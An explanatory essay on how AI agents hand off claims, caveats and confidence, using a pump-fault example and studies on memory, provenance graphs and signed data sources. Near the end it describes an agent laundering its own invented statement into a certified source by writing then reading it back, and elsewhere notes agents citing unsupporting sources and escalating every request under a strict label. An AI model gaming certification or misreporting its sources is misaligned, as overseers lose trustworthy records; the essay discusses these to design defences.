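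Even when claims are recorded separately, combining them can add a claim that has no evidence. Suppose two well-supported records contain "a bearing in the pump is worn" and "lubrication is overdue". A summarising agent joins them into "the bearing is worn because lubrication is overdue", but there is no evidence for the causal link. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) handles this by checking a stored statement twice. The first check covers each claim separately, and the second covers anything else the statement asserts, such as a relation between two claims or which person has a trait.

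The sender should write one record per claim and count a causal link as a separate claim. To limit the number of records, the sender can write them only for claims that someone might act on. The maintenance planner who wants to change the lubrication interval for six pumps is acting on the causal link, so that link needs a record.

### Free text or fixed fields

A program can reject a record with an empty fixed field, but Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Without Rules* that fixed fields don't by themselves make a model keep its caveats. Their agents summarised short transcripts containing phrases that limited how a fact should be used, such as "not confirmed" or "Alex told me this privately". The score is 1 if all such phrases survive word for word and 0 if all are lost.

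| Format of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Free text, with an instruction to keep the limits | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Template with headed sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Typed fields | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The typed fields did worse than the simple template with all three models. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* describes such formats as fragile and uses plain text under three fixed headings instead.

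For the receiver, though, typed fields worked very well when their contents were correct. In another test, Wang, Goyal and colleagues attached to each fact a correct list of who was allowed to see it. The next agent then leaked private information in none of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek, compared with 36 of 48 without the lists. When the researchers reversed the lists, the leaks rose to 44 and 38. A program that checks only whether a field is filled in would have accepted the reversed lists.

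Fixed fields also have no place for things nobody anticipated. When Bishop and colleagues sorted the players' notes, they found that about 35% of the average report was advice, priorities and warnings, none of which their structured method could represent. The players were new to the task, so advice probably seemed more valuable to them than it would to a trained crew. But a pump operator would want a remark like "this sensor has been odd since the repair in March", and it fits none of the nine fields well.

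A mixed format seems best on this evidence. Software should fill typed fields for the values that programs act on, such as times, status and source. The sending agent can write the evidence, the alternatives and the deciding check as text under fixed headings, with a space for remarks at the end.

### Where to put the caveat

A separate "unverified" label is easy to add, but some agents ignore it. Kwon gave agents a false stored note that Alice was an administrator and counted how often they wrongly approved her requests. When the note was a flat statement, all five models did so 77% of the time. Adding that nobody had verified the note lowered the rate to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not change it for GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B.

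Stating the doubt in the claim itself worked much better. In a related test with the same five models, a note that described Alice's role as recorded but never verified led to wrong approvals at most 1% of the time. "Probably" was less reliable. It stopped wrong approvals by the two Claude models, but the other three still wrongly approved between 24% and 40% of the time. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" the same as a flat statement. The larger and newer GPT-5.4 almost always treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt too, so this weakness may be fading.

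Kwon also tried a stronger label, with instructions not to trust the note and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The wrong approvals stopped, but the agents escalated every request, even when the note was correct, because the label gave them no way to tell a correct note from an incorrect one.

None of these tests compared a caveat placed with the claim to the same caveat at the end of a message. But a caveat at the end would be lost when someone copies the claim, like the notice at the top of the shift log. So the doubt should appear both in the status field, for programs, and in the claim's own sentence, for whoever reads or copies it.

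### How much detail receivers can use

When space is short, models drop caveats first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues repeated their test with a limit of one sentence and 25 words. Retention of the facts needed for the task was 0.97 or above for all three models. Retention of hedges fell to 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek, and retention of phrases saying whose information it was fell to 0.29 and 0.08. The transcripts averaged only 29 words, so the models had to cut very little. A designer who wants a short log should therefore apply the length limit only to the visible text, not to the other fields.

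The visible text still has to leave out most of the record. To choose what to include, Bishop and colleagues suggest estimating how much effort the receiver would need to find each fact without the report, and putting the facts that need the most effort first. They compared an exhaustive report with a selective one that concentrated on unfinished tasks. The selective report contained a median of 52% of the available facts, against 68% for the exhaustive one. They estimated that it saved the next player about as much searching in total, and about 70% more per token. No next player read the reports, so the comparison can't show at what length people stop reading, and none of the other studies here measured that either.

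The text shown to the night operator could be: "Probable bearing wear on the cooling-water pump (70%), or a faulty sensor (25%). No hand reading in the log since the alarm at 01:55." That is about 25 words, and a link can lead to the rest. The link helps only if the operator opens it at the right moment.

### Agent memories that keep sources attached

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built an agent memory on this plan. It stores short summaries, each linked to the pages it summarizes in an unalterable log. When a question arrives, a small model checks whether the relevant summaries are enough to answer it. If not, the system opens the linked pages and searches further if it has to.

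On LoCoMo, a benchmark of 1,540 questions about long conversations, the system answered 75.5% correctly from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always searched the log. When the small model decided whether to search, the system scored 85.1%. Zhu and colleagues report that this used 54.1% fewer input tokens than always searching, but that figure excludes the tokens the small model reads. Including them reduces the saving to about 46%. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval, the three scores were 67.8%, 80.8% and 75.2%, so letting the small model decide recovered only a little over half of the accuracy lost by using summaries alone.

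The links made less difference than the log. When Zhu and colleagues switched off the links and let the system search the whole log instead, accuracy on the questions that needed the log fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. Knowing when to look was harder. The small model opened the log for only 72% of the LoCoMo questions that the log could answer and the summaries could not. Summaries often kept the topic but lost the detail, for example by replacing "Sweden" with "her home country", so they could look sufficient. "The pump has a bearing failure" also looks complete, so the visible text has to mention the doubtful sensor. Otherwise, an operator has no obvious reason to open the link.

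*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores original passages, search cues such as names and dates, and claims as separate types. Every claim must link to at least one passage, and only claims can enter an answer as facts. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark with very long conversations, the system scored 48.3 on average, against 40.7 for the next best system. On questions with contradictory information, it scored 32.3, against 20.6. But on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, other systems did better on two of the three measures when all of them used GPT-4.1-mini, and on one when they used GPT-4.1.

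Jin and colleagues got their best LoCoMo results when they stored about 12 claims per page of conversation and used about six, with their evidence, for each answer. Performance fell when they stored more claims per page, probably because the extra ones overlapped. This result concerns models rather than people, but it is a reason not to write a record for every sentence in the log.

Both benchmarks test whether an agent remembers a conversation correctly, so they treat the conversation as the truth. But in a plant, the log can be wrong. A memory that checks only whether a passage supports the claim would accept "the pump has a bearing failure", because the log contains those words. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) also records what each source has the authority to establish. It ranks claims by how far they bind the agent, from descriptions up to permissions, and never lets a claim rank higher than its source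 allows. A sentence in a retrieved document therefore counts only as a description, even if it looks like a permission. Under the same rule, the summarising agent's line would still count as a generated statement.

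## How to state confidence so the receiver can use it

The pump record gives the diagnosing agent's confidence as "70%" and lists the alternatives in a separate field. Many formats have room for only one, so a designer may have to choose. Besides a number or a list of weighted alternatives, the sender could include a word such as "likely", a reason for doubt, or a signal taken from the model's internal state.

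### Why "70%" does not point to the sensor

Suppose a second pump raises an alarm on the same night, and its diagnosing agent gives 70% to bearing wear, 28% to a misaligned shaft and 2% to a faulty sensor. If the log shows only "bearing wear, 70%" for both pumps, the alarms look identical, but they need different checks. A handheld reading has a one-in-four chance of coming out normal and preventing a needless shutdown at the first pump, but only a one-in-fifty chance at the second, where the operator would do better to have someone look at the shaft.

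The weights also let the operator use evidence that the agent never had. Suppose a separate sensor on the first pump's motor shows nothing unusual. The operator thinks this is three times as likely if the vibration sensor is faulty as it is under the other explanations. Multiplying each weight by how well its explanation fits the new observation gives

$$0.70 \times 1 : 0.25 \times 3 : 0.05 \times 1 = 0.70 : 0.75 : 0.05,$$

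or about 47%, 50% and 3%. A faulty sensor is now narrowly the leading explanation. (This works only if the motor reading was not already part of the diagnosis.) An operator who had received only the 70% couldn't do the sum, because they wouldn't know how much of the other 30% belonged to the sensor. Training the agent to be better calibrated wouldn't help with that.

| Form | For the pump | What it preserves | What it loses | Who can read it |
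|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "70%" | How much doubt there is | What else it could be, and why | People and programs |
| Word | "Likely" | Roughly how much doubt there is | The position within a wide range | People, though they read it differently |
| Weighted alternatives | Wear 70%, sensor 25%, other 5% | How much doubt there is and which check would reduce it | Why the weights are what they are | People and programs, if the format has room |
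| Reason for doubt | "One sensor, no hand reading" | What to check | How much the doubt matters | People and language models |
| Internal-state signal | 64 numbers for each explanation | Details the model didn't put into words | Any meaning a person could see | A program trained on that particular model |

A confidence figure from a language model can also be less exact than it looks. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence. The answers clustered near the top of the scale and came in multiples of five, which is how people talk about confidence, and the researchers suggest that the models were imitating them. So a model's "70%" may be closer to a conventional phrase than to a measurement. Software with access to the model can instead read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Earlier research found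 these probabilities more accurate than stated confidence, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024).

### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues call it "confidence laundering" when one component passes on an uncertain decision in a form that hides the uncertainty, and the next component relies on it too much. They blame the interfaces, which pass on the answer but not how close the alternatives came. In their notation, the interface turns the sender's distribution $\pi$ over possible outputs into a single output $\Phi(\pi)$, and two very different distributions can produce the same output.

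A designer might hope that the receiver could judge the reliability of the output for itself. But any score $g$ that the receiver computes from the output alone has to be the same in both cases:

$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2)).$$

A reviewing agent that sees only "the pump has a bearing failure" can't tell whether the diagnosing agent was 98% or 36% sure. Unless it finds new evidence, which it often should look for, it must reach the same verdict in both cases.

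The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on how often confident and doubtful senders produce the same output, which has to be settled by experiment. In one of two experiments, Shi and colleagues gave several language models upstream outputs with and without an uncertainty signal, and every model was less overconfident with the signal. That is encouraging, but a receiver that distrusted everything, like the agents in Kwon's tests that escalated every request, would also be less overconfident.

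The other experiment compared ways of passing on the doubt. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts, with the help of a web search. It answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and measured how widely they were spread, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all 20 answers agree, $H$ is zero. A predictor then had to work out from the handoff whether the question was one on which the model's answers varied a lot.

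| What the sender passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the answer alone were slightly better than guessing. Adding a score closed about a fifth of the gap between the answer alone and the internal signal, and the written description closed about two thirds of it.

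The accuracy column is less impressive than it looks because 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain by the paper's strictest definition. If the predictor was tested on the same mix, it could have scored 79% by answering "uncertain" every time.

A bigger problem is that the experiment measured whether the model gave consistent answers, not whether they were correct. A diagnosing agent that mistakes every faulty sensor for bearing wear would give the same wrong answer 20 times and count as certain. The internal signal also had an advantage because it came from the model whose consistency the predictor was estimating.

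### What an internal signal costs

Shi and colleagues argue that a single score can't show why an output is risky or what to do about it, and that a written reason depends too much on its phrasing. They would rather pass on part of the model's internal state, the numbers it computes while producing its output. The simplest way is to train a small program to turn those numbers into a risk score, but that produces a single score again. A richer option is to compress the numbers into a few extra inputs for the receiving model, and the richest is to hand over part of the state directly.

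Passing an internal signal requires a compatible receiver and access to the sender's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface often don't give. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read the signal, and recommend adding a readable summary wherever a person has to inspect the handoff. The night operator would see only that summary, so an internal signal is an option only for handoffs between agents earlier in the chain.

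### LProp

In November 2026, the same group published a working version, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *LProp* first tests whether a model's internal states can predict actual mistakes, which answers the main objection to the group's earlier experiment. The internal states predicted mistakes at least somewhat better than the alternatives did. On HotpotQA with the model Qwen3-8B, a small program that read the internal states reached an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.753 for measuring the spread of ten sampled answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the lead over the best alternative was smaller, 0.719 against 0.694.

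LProp itself is a way for a receiver to revise what it inherits when new evidence arrives:

1. The sender looks at evidence that only it can see. It lists the possible answers, each with a weight and with 64 numbers that summarise the model's internal state for that answer.
2. The receiver gets this list and the question, then some new evidence, but not the sender's original evidence.
3. A small trained network combines the inherited weights with the weights that the new evidence suggests. It then moves each answer up or down, using the 64 numbers and the new evidence.
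4. The receiver chooses the answer with the highest weight. Its uncertainty is one minus that weight.

In symbols, if $b_i$ is the inherited weight of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is its weight on the new evidence, the revised weight is

$$w_i \propto \big[(1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,p_i\big]\,e^{\rho_i}.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how much the receiver relies on the new evidence's weights, and $\rho_i$ is the adjustment for that answer. For yes/no questions, $\alpha$ is zero and only the adjustment has an effect.

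In one multiple-choice statistics question, the sender put 92% on answer D and only 5% on B, which was correct. After the receiver saw a worked solution, the probability of B rose to 77%, and after a check of that solution it rose to 87%. The researchers picked this case because it worked, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen. It does show why unlikely answers are useful to include, since LProp can only recover answers on the sender's list, and a sender that dropped everything below 10% would have left B out.

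For the open-ended questions in HotpotQA, the list also includes an "other" entry, which can be given weight but which the receiver can't choose as its answer. The 5% for "other causes" at the pump serves the same purpose. If every listed explanation starts to look unlikely, that percentage should grow, and the operator should then stop choosing from the list.

Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other methods on four sets of questions, using two models. LProp had the best answers and the best AUROC in all eight settings. It also used the fewest tokens, on average 61% fewer than a method that keeps written explanations in memory and reflects on them. Its lead varied a lot. With Qwen3-8B, it answered 83.1% of BoolQ's yes/no questions correctly, against 78.7% for the best other method, but on mathematics it got 281 of 314 questions right, against 280. Some of the lead may come from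 training, because LProp's networks were trained on questions with known answers, while the other methods were trained only if they required it.

The most useful result for a designer comes from a follow-up test with Qwen3-8B, in which the researchers changed what the sender passed on. These are the totals for all four sets, 2,306 questions:

| Handoff | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None; the sender's first answer stands | 67.1% |
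| Weights only | 70.5% |
| A 128-token written summary of the sender's evidence | 74.4% |
| Weights and internal-state numbers | 75.9% |

The written summary achieved nearly three quarters of the full method's improvement over the weights alone. A person can read the summary and almost any model can use it, whereas LProp's numbers are tied to one model. In these tests, the same model acted as both sender and receiver. If a plant replaced its diagnosing agent with a newer model, someone might have to retrain the networks. For most systems, a gain of 1.5 percentage points does not justify that work.

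### Scores that lose their subject

A better confidence score doesn't help if it gets separated from what it describes. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) treats an uncertainty score as only one part of a statement. The other parts are what the score is about, what decision it is for, where in the system it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it. A handoff can keep the score the same and change any of these other parts.

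Suppose the diagnosing agent reports a 70% chance that a bearing is worn, and the maintenance system stores this on the work order as "confidence: 0.7". The planner may read that as a 70% chance that the pump will break down. Somebody else may write a rule that stops any pump whose work order shows a confidence above 0.65, although the agent produced the number to help people rank alarms. If the night operator copies the number into an email, the planner may think it is the operator's own estimate. A calibration test on the agent would not reveal any of these mistakes, because bearings it gives a 70% chance of being worn are still worn 70% of the time.

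Xia and colleagues conclude that failures of meaning often come before failures of arithmetic. They base this on reading the literature and did not count cases, so it is still unclear how common such failures are. Guarding against them takes little work, though. The sender can store the whole statement, "70% that a bearing in the cooling-water pump is worn", as one piece of text alongside the numeric field, and software can be set to show the number only with that text.

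### Words with fixed meanings

In the 1970s, according to Marchio, in *If the Weatherman Can*, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do. The rule that US agencies eventually adopted allows analysts to use words but fixes what they mean. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that contains the analytic standards mentioned earlier, sets out seven bands:

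| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A second set of terms for the same bands uses "probable" in place of "likely", and the directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets.

A fixed scale would stop the summarising agent from turning "70%" into "almost certain", but it works only for readers who know the scale. Bearing wear at the pump is correctly called "likely" and a faulty sensor, at 25%, "unlikely", but an operator who reads "unlikely" in the ordinary sense would not bother to fetch the handheld meter. The bands are also wide enough that chances of 56% and 79% get the same word, though only the higher one might justify a night-time shutdown.

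Even within one profession, people who don't share a scale can disagree about how much doubt a word expresses. *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* (Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which radiologists and primary care physicians did not agree well on how much doubt the phrases in radiology reports expressed. In another study it cites, radiologists and doctors from other specialties agreed well on phrases that expressed high certainty, such as "represents". If that holds generally, words convey confidence most reliably when the sender has little doubt.

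The sender's choice of words can also affect how the receiver feels. In a third study that Gärtner and colleagues cite, medical students who took over a patient with a "hypothesis" were more anxious about the uncertainty than students who took over the same patient with a "diagnosis". A sender who wants to sound reassuring therefore has a reason to write "diagnosis" regardless of the evidence.

### Doubt that doctors leave implicit

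Speakers express much of their doubt in a handoff without using words like "likely". Gärtner, Berberat and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit expression of uncertainty*, studied how German medical students handed over simulated patients and classified the words and phrases that weaken or strengthen a statement without mentioning uncertainty. "At the moment", "so far" and "she said" weaken a statement, while "of course", "clearly" and "simply" strengthen it. Some sentences combine the two, such as "Of course one could maybe order" a test.

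In the 2022 study, 87 students each handed over three patients, and Gärtner and colleagues counted 3,384 of these expressions, about 13 per patient. 55% weakened the information and 45% strengthened it. Only 7% concerned the quality of the source or the evidence, such as "confirmed" or "according to". The most common weakening word was "maybe", which expresses doubt without giving the reason for it.

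The students' doubt was also hard to hear. They used the fewest weakening expressions for the two patients they most often diagnosed correctly, but they also used fewer strengthening ones, so the balance hardly changed. Weakening expressions made up between 53% and 57% of the total for each of the six patients. A receiver would have learned very little from whether the students sounded sure overall, and would have had to notice how many weakening and strengthening expressions they used.

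In *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students*, Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023) divided the handoffs in the same recordings into 6,358 pieces of reasoning and examined where students expressed doubt. When students reported facts, such as a test result, their wording strengthened the statement more often than it weakened it. When they concluded what the facts meant or what someone should do next, their wording more often weakened the statement. The students mostly expressed doubt where it belonged, in the conclusions the next doctor would act on, but they used words that are easy to miss.

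None of these studies tested whether the receivers noticed, and the speakers were students, who may hedge more or less than experienced doctors. A summarising agent that is short of space would probably drop these words first. If the night operator dictates "it's maybe the bearing, at the moment" into the log, an agent should ask what else the operator thinks it could be and record the answer.

### How people read a model's answers

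A person who reads a model's explanation has to guess the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this, using 301 US participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer.

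People who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Steyvers calls the difference between the model's confidence and people's confidence in it the calibration gap. In the university's account of the study (UC Irvine, 2025), he adds a "discrimination gap", which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Like the operator, most participants didn't know enough about the subject to check the answer and had to go by how it sounded.

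The researchers then had the models rewrite the explanations at three lengths, with opening words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This is good evidence that people can use plain statements of doubt if the sender puts them first. The study didn't test whether people would use percentages equally well.

People also trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Attaching a nine-field record to every claim might therefore make a weak diagnosis look well supported. However, the extra text in the experiment was explanation, and a field marked "no hand reading" should lower trust instead. A designer can test this by giving operators short and long versions of the same weak claim and asking how likely they think it is to be true.

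These models were older, and they were tested mostly on exam questions and trivia. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Xia and colleagues found one study in which expressions of doubt led users to check doubtful answers and made the users more accurate overall. But they say there is much less research on how people and organisations use such information than on the models themselves.

### Keeping the probability apart from its basis

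Even when the receiver understands exactly what 70% means, the number doesn't show how easily it could change. At the pump, a single handheld reading could move it to about 93% or close to zero. At a second pump, three instruments might agree on the vibration and a mechanic might have already ruled out the sensor, but the pattern fits wear in 70% of cases and a misaligned shaft in the rest. Another reading there would hardly change the 70%, so the operator should take the extra reading only at the first pump.

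This is why ODNI's directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgment. ODNI's guidance on sources lists factors that could weaken that basis, including the age of the information, the technical means of collecting it, and a source's access, motives and expertise. Most of these have a counterpart in a plant. For example, a sensor reading can be out of date, and a sensor on the motor has poor "access" to a bearing in the pump.

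Likelihood and confidence are easy to mix up when they share a sentence. "We have high confidence that a bearing failure is unlikely" contains the words "high confidence" and "bearing failure", and a tired reader might remember only those. A 2024 research note from the National Intelligence University reports that questions from senior officials revealed this kind of confusion. It also found that the criteria for confidence levels all put most weight on the quality of the sources, but only some counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies may therefore mean different things by "moderate confidence", which is a good reason to write out the basis for it.

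The Admiralty system, which NATO forces use to grade incoming reports, makes a similar separation earlier in the process. It gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A means the source is completely reliable and E that it is unreliable, while 1 means other sources have confirmed the information and 5 that it is improbable. F and 6 mean that reliability or credibility, respectively, cannot be judged. The grades are separate because the reliability of a source doesn't always match the truth of what it reports. With a single combined grade, a surprising report from a trusted source would look the same as a plausible report from a doubtful one, even though the surprising report needs checking against another source and the plausible one calls for checking the informant.

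The shift log is an official record, and operators have probably found it reliable for years. If they grade the pump's line by where they read it, it looks like an A. But no other source has confirmed the diagnosis, so the information can't be a 1, however reliable the log is. Because neither grade is a probability, an operator can't weigh "B3" against the cost of a shutdown, so the grades can supplement the percentages but not replace them.

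For the operator, the same separation takes two short lines: "Bearing wear 70%, faulty sensor 25%, other causes 5%. Basis: one vibration sensor, with no hand reading in the log." They give the probabilities and the reason for doubt in fewer words than the line proposed earlier, and the operator doesn't have to interpret "probable".

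## How to record sources by machine and withdraw a claim

A note such as "Basis: one vibration sensor" helps the operator only while it stays attached to the claim, and a language model that rewrites the log can drop it. Ordinary software can instead keep a record, which no agent rewrites, of what each agent read and produced. If the sensor turns out to be broken, someone can use that record to find every claim that depended on it.

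### The pump case as a graph

W3C's PROV model uses three types of node to describe how something came about. An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a sensor reading or a pump. An **activity** takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the night operator is an agent in this sense.

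| Relation | What it records | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity used an entity | Diagnosing used the 01:55 vibration reading |
| Generation | An activity produced an entity | Diagnosing produced the 70/25/5 split |
| Derivation | One entity came from another | The log line came from the diagnosis |
| Association | An agent had a role in an activity | The summarising agent did the summarising |
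| Delegation | An agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The summarising agent acted for the company that runs the plant |

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) draws such links as arrows from later things to earlier ones, so an investigator can start at a claim and follow the arrows back. From "the pump has a bearing failure", the path is:

1. The log line came from a summarising activity, which the summarising agent carried out and which used the diagnosis.
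2. The diagnosis came from a diagnosing activity, which the diagnosing agent carried out and which used the vibration reading and the pump's maintenance history.
3. The reading came from a measurement at 01:55, which the sensor agent carried out.

In the primer's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and traces the chart to the man who compiled it and the government dataset he used. The newspaper, the chart company and the government agency each supplied part of the record. A plant could similarly combine a sensor vendor's records with its own and see when two reports come from the same reading.

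The graph shows that the diagnosing agent opened the maintenance history, but not that the history affected the diagnosis. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. PROV sets no test for derivation, so whoever writes the record has to decide what counts.

PROV can also record who wrote a piece of provenance and when. This matters in the pump example because a link that the plant's software logged automatically deserves more trust than one the summarising agent reported about its own work.

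### Prompts, model calls and copied text

PROV dates from 2013 and has no specific node for a prompt. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds nodes for AI agents, their tool runs, each call to a model, the prompt and the response. Its software wraps the functions an agent calls, so it captures all this without asking the agent to describe its own work.

With these nodes, an investigator could tell where the 25% chance of a faulty sensor was lost. If it appears in the summarising agent's prompt but not in the response, the summarising agent omitted it. If it isn't in the prompt, it was lost earlier.

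The model is meant for any workflow that includes AI agents, and Souza and colleagues illustrate it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next layer, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the part. A query can trace a faulty choice back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, or forward to the later layers it influenced. The researchers demonstrated the queries on an imitation of the printer's workflow because the live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. The demonstration shows that the queries can be run, but it doesn't show how often they lead to the real cause.

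All of this depends on a link between the text and the store, which breaks when someone pastes the log line into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, put the agent's identity into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of its next words as it writes. An auditor who holds all the keys can later score each stretch of text against each key and find the points where the best match changes.

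The method needs control over how every agent's model generates words, and it identifies only who wrote the text, not the evidence for it. A six-word log line is probably also too short to carry a statistical signal. For the pump, it would be simpler to end the line with a record number, so that the number is copied along with the text.

### Links that software can log and links that someone has to judge

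In the June 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues extend PROV to nine relations. Two of them, support and contradiction, have no counterpart in PROV because they compare what two records say, not how they came about. The nine relations fall into four families, which differ in how anyone can establish them:

| Relations | How to establish them | A question about the pump |
|---|---|---|
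| Use, generate, update | Software can usually log them | Did the diagnosing agent open the maintenance history? |
| Derive | Check whether one text is a reworking of the other | Is the log line a reworked version of the diagnosis? |
| Trigger, depend on | Usually, rerun the agent without the item | Would the diagnosis have differed without the history? |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | Someone has to judge the content | Does the reading make bearing wear likely? |

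Wang and colleagues also label each link by whether the software recorded it, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. They rate declared links as the weakest, since an agent can cite a source that does not support its claim. A designer who stores this label can prevent a declared link from being treated as a recorded one.

The survey catalogues 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which tests the complete provenance chain. For example, a citation benchmark typically takes the cited source as given, without tracing it to the tool call or stored memory that produced it. The researchers collected papers by following citations from 15 starting works, so they could have missed a suitable benchmark. Still, a vendor who says a product "tracks provenance end to end" probably has no standard test result to prove it. The survey also found few reports of records that reveal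 tampering, so readers of most agent logs have to trust whoever keeps them.

### Signed responses

Cryptographic signatures are one defence against tampering. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) proposes a system modelled on the certificates that identify websites. A website's certificate identifies who runs the server but doesn't guarantee that the pages are accurate. In the proposed system, an authority for a field such as medicine or law audits an organisation, then certifies the key with which the organisation signs its data. The certificate should last no more than a year, and renewing it requires a new audit. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document rather than a standard, and this version expired on 2 September 2026.

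Suppose the plant's measurement database is a certified source, and the diagnosing agent asks it for the latest vibration reading. An intermediary program, which Bondar calls the provenance layer, stands between the two:

1. The agent submits its query with a fresh random number, and the intermediary records both.
2. The intermediary looks up the database in a registry and checks that its certificate is still valid. If not, it rejects the query.
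3. The intermediary forwards the query, the random number and the agent's identity.
4. The database finds the reading, adds the time and signs the whole exchange.
5. The intermediary verifies the signature. If the check fails, it logs the failure and withholds the response.
6. The intermediary packs the signed exchange together with the database's certificate and the chain of certificates up to a top-level authority.
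7. The intermediary adds the exchange to a log in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a later change to any entry shows up in those that follow.
8. The agent receives the reading with its certificate, or a rejection.

The signature in step 4 covers five things:

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{Sign}_K\big(H(q \,\|\, r \,\|\, t \,\|\, n \,\|\, a)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $r$ the response, $t$ the time, $n$ the random number and $a$ the agent's identity. $H$ turns them into a short fingerprint, which the database signs with its secret key $K$. Without the random number, an attacker could record yesterday's normal reading and replay it tonight.

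A valid signature shows that the holder of the database's key gave exactly this response to this query, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the response is true. A database that receives 7.9 mm/s from a sensor with a loose cable will sign 7.9 mm/s, and the chance of a faulty sensor stays at 25%. Bondar puts both wrong data from a certified source and mistakes in the agent's reasoning outside the scope of the draft.

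The signature doesn't cover interpretations either, so it applies to the number but not to the summarising agent's sentence, "the pump has a bearing failure". If the log shows a "certified" badge beside that sentence, the operator may well think someone certified the failure. Bondar objects to systems that judge content because their "certified" label can give weak claims undeserved credibility, but a label on sources could do the same.

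The draft grades systems by four levels:

| Level | What the system provides | Bondar's example of where it suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, which is the default for current agents | Exploratory research |
| 1 | A log of sources and their responses, perhaps without signatures | General information retrieval |
| 2 | Signed responses, certified keys and a check of every signature | Business intelligence |
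| 3 | All of level 2, plus an intermediary that no outside call can bypass, a log that reveals tampering, and protection against agents certifying their own words | Medical decision support |

For a pump on a plant's own network, level 1 may provide most of the benefit. It shows which reading the diagnosis used, and someone needs to know that to withdraw the diagnosis. Signatures matter more when data crosses between organisations or when somebody has a motive to alter the log.

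The higher levels can also exclude useful evidence, because under the draft a response without a valid certificate has zero warrant and the agent may not reason from it. If a mechanic phones in a normal reading from a handheld meter, the diagnosing agent would have to ignore it and go on trusting the signed value from the suspect sensor. A plant that adopts the scheme therefore needs a way for people to enter signed observations.

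### When an agent reads back its own words

An agent with permission to write to a certified source can get a certificate for something it made up. It writes a statement to the source and later queries it, and the source returns the statement with a valid signature. Bondar checked a simplified model of the system with TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can explore all their states. The program found this loop within three steps when agents could influence the sources, but not in any of the 286 states it explored when they couldn't.

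Under the draft, a level 3 system must adopt at least one of three remedies. The system can give agents read-only access to certified sources, assign zero warrant to data that the querying agent wrote itself, or put whatever agents write through an institutional process, such as quality control, before anyone can query it as evidence.

The second remedy does not cover the pump case. The summarising agent writes "the pump has a bearing failure" to the shift log, and the morning shift's agent reads it. Because the morning agent did not write the line, the rule does not apply, and the agent gives the line the log's full authority. A designer should apply the rule to anything that any agent in the pipeline wrote. The source type in the handoff record makes such text easy to recognise.

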